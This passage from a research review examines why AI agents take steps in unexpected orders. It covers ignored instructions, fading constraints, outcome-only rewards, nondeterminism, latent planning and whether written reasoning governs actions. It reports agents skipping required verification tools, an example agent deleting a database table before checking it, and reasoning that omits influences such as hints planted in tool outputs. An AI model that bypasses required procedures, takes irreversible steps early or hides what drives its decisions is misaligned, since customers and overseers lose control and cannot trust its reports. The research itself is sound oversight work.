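Liu and colleagues gave the agents a reordered plan that conflicted with their habit, telling them to patch before writing a reproduction test. On the bugs it fixed, Devstral-small covered nearly all the phases and had an average POC of 0.75. It would get the same score by ignoring the change and using the old order every time, since one of the four phases would then be out of place.

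(The scores of the other models on this plan are harder to interpret. According to the paper's labelling rule, a new test counts as reproduction only if it comes before the first edit to the application's code. It is unclear how an agent that obeyed the reordered plan could have earned full marks.)

These experiments show that models have default workflows, which can override an instruction. Liu and colleagues neither trained the models nor examined their training data, so the experiments don't show which part of training produced the defaults. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on bug fixes, with the steps in a different order for each copy, and then giving both copies the same plan. The experiments also leave open whether a model represents its default workflow internally as a plan or only tends to follow one kind of step with another.

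### Long contexts

The plan may also lose influence as the context fills up. Liu and colleagues tested this with their reminders, which put the plan back near the end of the context every five steps. The agents fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. With the other three models, the reminders may have helped by bringing the agent back to the task, with little effect on the order of its steps.

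Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a scripted debugging job and eight formatting rules. Some rules required an element, such as an incident number in every response, and others banned one, such as bullet points. Extra tool descriptions lengthened the context by about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 but in only 33% at turn 16, while it never left out the incident number. Across the models, failures increased with the number of tokens in the context, but the number of turns made no significant difference. Repeating the rules restored compliance.

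This could matter for order, because an ordering constraint is partly a prohibition. "Do not delete the table until you have checked it" forbids deletion until the check is done. If such prohibitions fade while requirements persist, an agent will complete every required task but fail to wait. The models that Elkoussy and Perez tested showed this pattern, mostly making the right calls in the wrong order. But the link between fading prohibitions and ordering errors is a guess, since Gamage tested only formatting rules. In the two models that Gamage also tested with neutral padding of similar length, most of the effect came from the content of the tool descriptions rather than their length.

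Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Nine older models carried out chains of dependent operations, such as updating account balances. With the full history in context, each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44. When Mittal shortened the context and kept the number of operations the same, each doubling lowered them by 0.69. If length were the main problem, a shorter context should have helped. However, the shortened context also left out much of the agent's own earlier work, which it may have needed. Mittal measured whether answers were correct rather than whether agents obeyed an instruction, so both studies can be right.

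The best evidence on newer models comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), a study of 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions told the agent to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. Neither the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines) nor the position of the instruction had a detectable effect on compliance. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session, which at a constant rate would more than halve them over 15 functions. Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, which would be unexpected if a steadily growing context were the cause. McMillan found this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it.

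It is therefore fairly well established that agents become less compliant as they work, but much less clear that context length is the cause. Of these experiments, only Liu and colleagues' experiment with reminders measured the order of steps.

### Rewards that ignore order

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in highly rewarded attempts. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. *OPRD* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out that this final check reduces the whole run to a pass or a fail, so it cannot represent requirements that apply at a particular point during the run.

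In the database example, suppose the reward is 1 if the new table is complete at the end and 0 otherwise. Whenever the migration copies every row, an agent that deletes the old table before checking the new one gets 1, and so does an agent that checks first. Training therefore reinforces both orders equally, and it may favour leaving out the check if that makes a run less likely to hit a time limit.

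This mechanism is plausible, but it is still a conjecture that it explains what current agents do. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a reward for the outcome alone and once with a reward for order as well. Elkoussy and Perez did the second half of this test when they raised a small model's compliance by rewarding compliance, but their main experiment had no outcome-only version for comparison.

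### Chance

Agents also vary between runs with the same instructions. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times with identical settings. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of the 497 SWE-bench Verified bugs were fixed in some runs but not in others.

Most of this variation begins with how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score z and converting the scores into probabilities:

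pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the choice varies. Suppose the migration has just finished and only two tokens are possible, "count" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of 1. At T = 1, the model writes "count" 73% of the time and "delete" 27% of the time. At T = 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

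*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one token can alter a whole run. A different token can lead to a different tool call, and the result of that call can affect every later choice.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 traces of coding agents and found that runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, even at a temperature of 0. In one pair of runs, an agent had to change a component of the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the problem. This pair shows how early runs can diverge, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused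 the different outcomes.

At a temperature of 0, the same input should always give the same output. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab examined why it doesn't. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) summarises the main reason. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the sums. An agent's next step can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

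The differences are tiny and matter only when the choice is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. Batching could therefore change whether an agent checks or deletes when the two are about equally likely, but it is unlikely to do so when the agent was almost certain to check.

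Some serving systems have begun to adopt software that gives the same result for any batch size, but it is slower. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable results forced the whole batch onto the slower software and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why developers mostly reserve repeatable results for debugging and verification.

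Small chances of variation add up over many steps. Suppose an agent takes its usual next step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it follows its usual sequence for 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even at 99% per step, the chance is only about 60%.

Real steps depend on one another, and some leave the agent more choice than others. After opening a file, for example, an agent nearly always reads it. But a few open choices can make the usual sequence as unlikely as many slightly uncertain ones do. A run with 45 forced steps and five choices that each go the usual way 60% of the time has a 0.6⁵ chance of following the usual sequence, also about 8%. Most of the other sequences may be harmless, so the calculation shows only that a developer who has watched one successful run should not expect the next to be identical.

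### Parallel calls and sub-agents

Sometimes no model chose the order of events. Many models can return several tool calls in one message, and some scaffolds run these calls at the same time. If the message contains a row count that takes a minute and a table deletion that takes a second, the table is gone before the count finishes, even if the model listed the count first. Running the calls one after another would only partly solve the problem. The model wrote both calls before seeing either result, so the deletion goes ahead whatever the count is, unless the scaffold stops it.

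Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models in their benchmark batched calls as a shortcut when following the procedure exactly became burdensome. This is their interpretation of the traces, and they did not test it separately.

*Sub-agents* create a similar problem on a larger scale. An agent can hand parts of a job to other agents, each of which has its own context and runs its own loop. Suppose one sub-agent backs up the database while another migrates the records, checks them and deletes the old table. Each does its own work in a sensible order, but the backup can happen at any of four points among the other three steps, and only the first, before the migration, is acceptable. The order depends on how fast the tools and servers respond, unless the main agent or the scaffold makes the second sub-agent wait for the backup.

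The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of steps. Two agents with m and n steps can interleave them in (m + n)!/(m! n!) ways, which is 184,756 for two agents with ten steps each.

The scaffold can also reorder steps. Hydari and Iqbal include retries, timeouts and fallback paths among the sources of variation. For example, a scaffold might stop waiting for a slow migration and start it again while the first attempt is still running. The second attempt could then write to the new table after the agent has checked it.

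There are few measurements of how often concurrency produces a bad order. When it does, the model's reasoning will not contain the explanation, because timing determined the order. Rewording the plan would do little to prevent this, but the scaffold can still enforce the correct order.

### When departing from the plan helps

A plan is its author's guess about what will work, and an agent may discover during the run that the guess was wrong. When Liu and colleagues removed the standard plan, each model they tested fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan. Much of this was chance, but 4 to 16 bugs per model remained after the researchers excluded those whose outcome varied between runs. In these cases, the plan had told the agent to reproduce the bug first, and the agent had written a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without that instruction,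 the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

An agent that can see the whole procedure can also work around mistakes in it. In a pilot by Schabert and Peters, a customer-service procedure mistakenly placed the decision whether to escalate a case before the check for whether it was already resolved. Agents that received the procedure one step at a time did 14 percentage points worse than agents that had all of it. After the researchers reordered the steps, the gap shrank to 4 points. In the main experiment, releasing one step at a time lowered the raw accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 points, and the losses were greatest in procedures where an early decision depends on what comes later.

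Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal rather than try to maximise it. That seems right for fixing bugs, where developers can test the result. But the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are public, so a departure may appear to help only because the model saw the fix in training and didn't need to reproduce the bug. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for the patches that agents got right without a plan.

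For other jobs, the procedure is part of what the customer is paying for. In the business-verification task that Schabert and Peters tested, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed the procedure. Kimi K2.5 reached 48% of its correct answers without calling any of the prescribed verification tools. A bank with a legal duty to verify its customers could not count these runs as successes.

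## Is there a plan inside the model that could be read?

Devstral-small, one of the coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested, went through its usual four phases even when nobody gave it a plan. It may have had an outline of the whole job from the start, or each kind of step may have prompted the next. If it had an outline, the model has a *latent plan*, an internal representation of later output that shapes its current output. Researchers who could read that plan might find the reason for a strange order of steps before the agent takes them. But if each step only prompted the next, there is nothing to read until the model picks each step.

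### Programs with an explicit plan

Automated planners are the easy case, because they produce a complete plan before anyone carries out the first step. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives an example in which two rovers have to sample rock and soil and take a picture. The planner's solution takes 53 time units and has Rover0 sample the rock. A user asks why Rover1 didn't do it. To answer, Fox and colleagues remove Rover0's sampling action and run the planner again. In the new plan, Rover1 does everything, which takes 63 time units.

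The answer "because that would take longer" doesn't explain to the user why Rover0 now does nothing. The reason is in the problem description. Rover0 can't reach the soil and only Rover1 has the right camera, so the only job Rover0 can do is sample the rock.

Krarup and colleagues answer questions about order in the same way, by forcing the reverse order. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes this approach, which is particularly useful when an early step serves a much later need. Fox and colleagues mention a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, for no obvious reason. The reversal was needed for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to make the change.

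The order of an agent's steps sometimes surprises people because they misunderstand the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before moving, or it may fall over. A user who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. Their method compares the robot's model of the task with the user's and searches for the smallest correction to the user's model that would make the robot's plan the best available. In this example, the user only needs to learn that moving requires a tucked arm.

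This comparison requires both models in a form a program can search. Nobody has written down the equivalent for a language-model agent, so researchers must look for a plan in the numbers the language model computes.

### Why predicting a later word is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time, and this process doesn't require it to choose later tokens in advance. To find out whether it does, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts something from them, such as a word the model will write later.

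In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen argue that a successful probe does not prove planning. Suppose a model writes the even numbers: 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict the number the model will write five places later, although the model only has to add two each time. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

They therefore set two conditions for latent planning:

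- **Forward planning:** the model has a representation of a word or concept that causes it to output that word or concept later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write text beforehand that makes the word or concept fit.

After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin before it writes "is Austin". If removing the representation stops the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

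Both conditions are about causes. Testing them requires an intervention, in which researchers change the representation and see whether the output changes accordingly.

### Rabbits, habits and accountants

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes such an intervention, which researchers at Anthropic carried out on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model received the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, the researchers found active *features* (patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts) for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the second line ended in "a powerful habit" instead.

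The words before the rhyme changed as well, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. This is good evidence that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, though the plan here covers only one line of verse.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a" for the right reason, a model needs to represent "accountant" first. All the models were good at producing "a", the more common word. Only the largest produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

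The researchers found features for the upcoming noun and changed them. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had wrongly preferred "a". This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to answer the possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would involve no planning. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to represent the answer, 1, before it can choose between "is" and "are", and "is 1" is hardly a fixed phrase.

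Results were weaker for couplets. The largest model completed about 60% of them with a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyming sound and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new sound in up to about 40% of cases, which is forward planning. But they did little to adapt the rest of the line to the new rhyme. With the new sound's features boosted, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the beginning of their original line as after the beginning they wrote under the intervention.

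### Short and unused plans

A model can often improvise, so good output is weak evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the model had apparently written most of the line before choosing a rhyme.

On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one program. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, which is easy once the digits are sorted. A feature for "sort" was active before the model wrote its first word of code. When the researchers suppressed it, the model began building the number without sorting the digits first, and the program failed its tests. This resembles a plan for the order of steps, since the feature determined whether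 sorting came first. But when the feature was not suppressed, the model wrote "sort" almost immediately, so the plan was very short.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can mislead by finding information at a point where the model doesn't use it. They tested models from three families on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because these models relied throughout on the last word of the first line rather than on the rhyme information at the line break.

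The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). The difference between the models is much clearer, and it shows that size alone does not determine whether a model plans in this way, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

Rhymes may be an unusually favourable case. When Ma and Rui tried to predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

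How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar or on finding paths through a network of points. They measured how much information the activations before the answer shared with the model's internal states later in the answer. This fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token in the grammar task, but stayed high in path-finding. On short paths, the activations before the answer shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate point than with the choice of the first. The researchers suggest that the model may partly work backwards from the goal.

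The activations also contained more information about a correct path that the model didn't take than about an incorrect one. If something similar happens in agents, a model might represent several acceptable orders before following one of them. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured associations and didn't intervene, so their results don't establish latent planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

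### A puzzle game with a readable plan

Researchers have found much longer plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks are tiny compared with language models (one has 1.29 million parameters), and they learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game.

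In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions map the upcoming moves. Probes that received only the board position did far worse, which suggests that the others were reading the network's plan rather than computing a solution from the board.

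The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long route. When they changed its last layer to represent the long route, the network solved the level that way in 98.8% of attempts. In levels where the network had to choose a route for a box, it did so in 80.6% of attempts. Random changes of similar size produced the long route in only 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

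Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they altered the plan by changing the represented direction of a box's next move, the box went that way in 49% of cases. Many of the failed changes would have made the puzzle unsolvable. The figure rose to 83% when they counted a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. In most cases, the network returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering.

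*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later located the plan in particular parts of the network. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board, and 59 of them hold planned moves. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 planning channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

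The plan includes the order of moves. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. Some channels store moves that are due soon, and others store the second box's move for later. Once the first box has crossed, the second box's move shifts to the channels for moves due soon. A researcher who reads these channels can therefore tell which box will cross first before either reaches the square.

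Explaining why the network settled on that order is harder, because it requires following how the network built the plan. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, the network removes the last few moves, and a different path can replace it. Bush and colleagues see signs that the network evaluates alternatives as it plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that it compares plans by expected value, though they had low confidence in this negative result.

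### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting point without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. They argue that this gives the network time to compute. The network keeps improving its plan at every step, and walking in a circle delays the first irreversible push.

Several observations support this. Most of the 13,702 recorded circles began in the first five steps of a level. When a circle began, the plan was worse than at the same point in other runs (a probe score of 51% against 68%), and it then improved about 60% faster per step.

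The interventions are more convincing because they gave the network time without making it walk in circles. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with a wait of the same length, the player followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. It then waited more and circled less, but the total time spent on both stayed roughly constant. A few circles may still be accidents.

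This strange sequence of steps has a well-supported internal cause that the trace alone would not have revealed. The method that Fox and colleagues use for planners would not have helped either, because forbidding the circle and replanning would show only that a shorter solution exists, which anyone watching could already see. The circle achieves nothing on the board, so its effects there cannot explain it.

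A coding agent might reread a file for a similar reason, but that is only a guess. The example does show why it is risky to assume that a step with no visible use has no function.

### Probes on language-model agents

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell an agent's promising steps from its unpromising ones using the model's activations. The agent was Llama-2-7B, an old and small language model, which they trained to act in two text-based simulations. It carries out simple experiments in ScienceWorld and does household tasks in ALFWorld. They labelled each step by running the agent onwards from that point many times and averaging the final scores.

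For steps 2 to 10, the probes were right in 83% to 100% of cases on familiar kinds of ScienceWorld task. On unfamiliar kinds, accuracy was at least 73%, except for one result of 50%. In ALFWorld, it ranged from 60% to 95%. These figures may rest on few examples, because every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test set of 20 cases per step.

The probes estimate whether the run is going well, but they don't identify the agent's next action, let alone the order of the remaining ones. PrefixGuard makes a similar estimate from the trace alone, so the probes' accuracy doesn't by itself show that the activations contain information missing from the trace.

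Kaur and colleagues also pushed the activations towards "success" at step 3, which raised accuracy in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. Three other methods, which took more computing time, raised it by 2.8% to 6.8%. In one example, the instructions were to attend to a thermometer and then to an unknown substance. The original agent took these steps in the wrong order and got stuck, while the adjusted agent took them in the right order. This suggests the intervention can affect order, but a single example can't show how often it does.

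### A plan for fifty tool calls

The Sokoban probes also reached 50 steps ahead, but each step was a move in one of four directions on a fully visible board. The researchers knew what form a plan would take, so they could train a probe for each square. Tool calls have no such fixed form. A single call may contain a long command with file names and search terms, and its result may change what the agent should do next. If each call takes 100 tokens, 50 calls take 5,000, not counting tool results, while the plans in the rhyme experiments reach perhaps ten tokens ahead.

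An agent need not have a complete plan for 50 calls before the run, and often it couldn't. The database agent, for example, can't plan the exact command that will repair an error it has not yet seen. It might have an outline, such as back up, migrate, check and delete, and fill in the details later. It might also write an outline in its reasoning, but that text may not govern its actions. Or it might have no outline. The loop returns every result to the model, so an agent could complete a long job in a sensible order by choosing one reasonable step at a time, much as Gemma-2-2B found a rhyme at the last word.

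Today's agents may plan further ahead than these experiments suggest. The experiments used models well behind the current best, and in the Qwen-3 family, larger models planned more. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning. During that training, the model always continues from the correct text, even if its own last prediction was wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own output, so a badly prepared step can spoil the rest of the attempt. Developers train agents this way, but experiments are needed to find out whether it produces longer latent plans.

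Researchers could run such an experiment on the database agent by searching its activations just after the migration for a representation of the coming deletion and suppressing it. If the agent then checked the row counts before deleting anything, and the steps leading up to the deletion changed too, that would be evidence of a latent plan. If they could find such a representation only as the model began to write the delete command, searching for an earlier plan would probably be wasted effort. It would be more useful for the developer to examine what was in the context at that moment and why it made deletion more likely than a check.

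## Does the reasoning an agent writes before it acts determine what it does?

Just before it deleted the old table, the database agent wrote that the migration had finished without errors and the table was no longer needed. This text was in the context when the model produced the delete command, so it could have influenced the command. But the model might have deleted the table whatever it had written.

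Researchers study this in two ways. In a *planting test*, they add an influence to the model's input, such as the notice about dropping the old table, and check whether the reasoning mentions it when the action changes. In an *editing test*, they change the reasoning, for example to "the row counts still need checking", and see whether the model still deletes the table.

An agent's written reasoning can determine what it does and still leave out what prompted that reasoning. Suppose a notice in a migration tool's output led the model to write that a table was no longer needed, and that sentence led it to delete the table. Editing the reasoning would then have a strong effect on the action. But because the reasoning didn't mention the notice, a developer who relied on it would not know to check the migration tool's output.

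### Planting an influence

Turpin and colleagues ran an early planting test in 2023. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the idea to newer models that reason at length before answering. A common hint in such tests is a line in the prompt claiming that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's study mentioned a hint less than 20% of the time when they relied on it.

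This doesn't mean that the rest of the reasoning was false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of the apparent unfaithfulness in such tests arises because the written reasoning is incomplete. The test has become harder to run. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine, but the post argues that the method is still useful.

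These tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models…*, compared hints from the two sources. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which a person's views could influence the answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models learned the person's views from either the user's message or the result of a tool call, in identical words. For answers that followed those views, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

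All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the person's views from raw material, such as a series of Slack messages, than when they received a summary.

This is a strict standard, since reasoning that mentioned the person's views without stating a decision to follow them didn't count. The experiment also measured answers rather than actions, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that written reasoning is especially likely to omit influences like a notice in a migration tool's output.

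Asking the models to be more open did not reliably narrow the gap in openness between tool results and user messages. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed at least partly because the models became less open about information from the user. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not close the gap either.

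### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports the most direct editing test on agents. The agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. It starts with a list showing which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and outputs the file's name but not its new lock status.

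The agent can always work out the answer from its history, because an odd number of flips reverses the opening value and an even number restores it. A move allowed at step 3 can break the rule at step 5, so the agent has to fit its steps around events it doesn't control.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small models that can act with or without reasoning first. They measured what share of the models' attempts to move or delete a file targeted locked files. With reasoning, this share fell from 22.8% to at most 2.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2% to at most 4.8% for Qwen3.5-9B.

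On a set of saved decisions, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and 6% with it. The extra computing time does not explain the improvement, because the rate was 47% when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an equal number of dots. An accurate table of every file's status lowered the rate only to 32%, and the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked. So the model seems to use its reasoning both to retrieve the facts and to connect them to what it is allowed to do.

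The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and had each model write its reasoning for both. Neither model ever moved the locked file when using the reasoning it had written for that version. But when Qwen3-8B received the reasoning it had written for the *unlocked* version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. For Qwen3.5-9B, both figures were 41 of 104. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

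The action appeared to follow the conclusion of the reasoning more than the facts stated before it. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the decision changed in just one pair. A developer who corrects a false premise in an agent's reasoning may therefore find that the agent goes ahead anyway, because the reasoning still contains the plan based on that premise.

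The result was less consistent in a harder set of pairs, where the file's lock had flipped once since the start. Swapped reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, up from 4. But it had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs, up from 7. The result's generality is also limited because both models are small and come from the same developer, and agents don't normally encounter transplanted reasoning.

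Old reasoning can also mislead an agent. The researchers found cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and the background job then locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning again, it moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its earlier notes in the context, and in 10 without them. Reasoning again made both models respond more to the change, although Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases. An agent may therefore take a badly timed step because of something it wrote several steps earlier, which was true at the time.

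### Sound execution of badly derived decisions

Mouseli and Moayedi's agents usually acted on their conclusions, but a conclusion may not follow from the reasoning before it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) examined separately whether poker-playing agents' conclusions follow from their reasoning and whether their actions match those conclusions.

Poker suits this purpose because a simple rule can settle many decisions. A player's *equity* is roughly their chance of winning the hand. The *pot odds* are the cost of staying in, divided by the pot including that payment:

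pot odds = call / (pot + call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.167. Wang told the agents to fold if their equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The agents had to write down their equity, the pot odds, the rule and their decision before acting.

In one hand, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly copied out the rule, which required a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. But the agent wrote that it would call because of the hand's "marginal strength", and then it called.

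Wang found that when agents explicitly labelled their decision, they rarely did something different. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 0.7% of cases, DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%. The agents were less reliable at deriving the decision from their reasoning. In 218 of the 653 Haiku errors for which Wang could read every line, the decision contradicted the rule Haiku had just written, although its equity estimate was reasonable. All but one of those decisions were too cautious.

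These contradictions made up 33.4% of Haiku's errors but only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of its decisions that contradicted the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

The measurement method mattered even more. Wang also tried to identify decisions by searching the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". This made Haiku appear to contradict itself in 26.4% of cases and Flash-Lite in 22.0%. Most of these contradictions were not real, because the reasoning often covers several moves before settling on one, and the search picked out the wrong one. Anyone who reports such contradictions should therefore explain how they identified the agent's stated decision.

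The low figures also have limits. They show that the label predicts the action well, which is useful, but they do not show why the agent chose that action. The agent writes its labelled decision just before it acts, so the two can easily agree even if the earlier reasoning affected neither.

A developer could apply the same approach to the database agent by requiring it to list the ordering constraints, the jobs it has finished and its next job, each on a labelled line. A program could then flag an agent that writes "no deletion before the check" and "check not done" but chooses deletion. This would identify the line where the contradiction occurs, but not why the agent broke its own rule.

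### Reversed premises and unchanged answers

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reached a much more negative conclusion about whether written reasoning determines the answer. Khanzadeh had a system based on GPT-4o answer questions, then reversed the first step of its reasoning and let it continue from there. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one example, the altered reasoning began with the claim that humans do not cause climate change, but the final answer was almost identical to the original.

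The systems Khanzadeh calls agents only answered questions. They called no tools and changed nothing, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning determines actions. The sample size is also unclear. The paper mentions 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, but the three percentages together would require at least 40 traces.

An unchanged answer can mean either that the written reasoning had no effect or that the model used it to correct the error. Khanzadeh reports that the model often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original position. If a model writes "that premise is wrong" and then answers correctly, its reasoning may have led it to that answer.

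Jia and Mu distinguished between these possibilities by taking questions that a model had answered correctly, introducing an error into one step of its reasoning and having it continue from that point. The model could ignore the error, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
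|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Before any alteration, Gemma's accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. The harder the questions were for the model, the more often an error in its reasoning changed the answer. Llama showed the same pattern. DeepSeek's model, which had learned from the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning, followed far fewer errors, and the share it followed did not rise steadily with difficulty.

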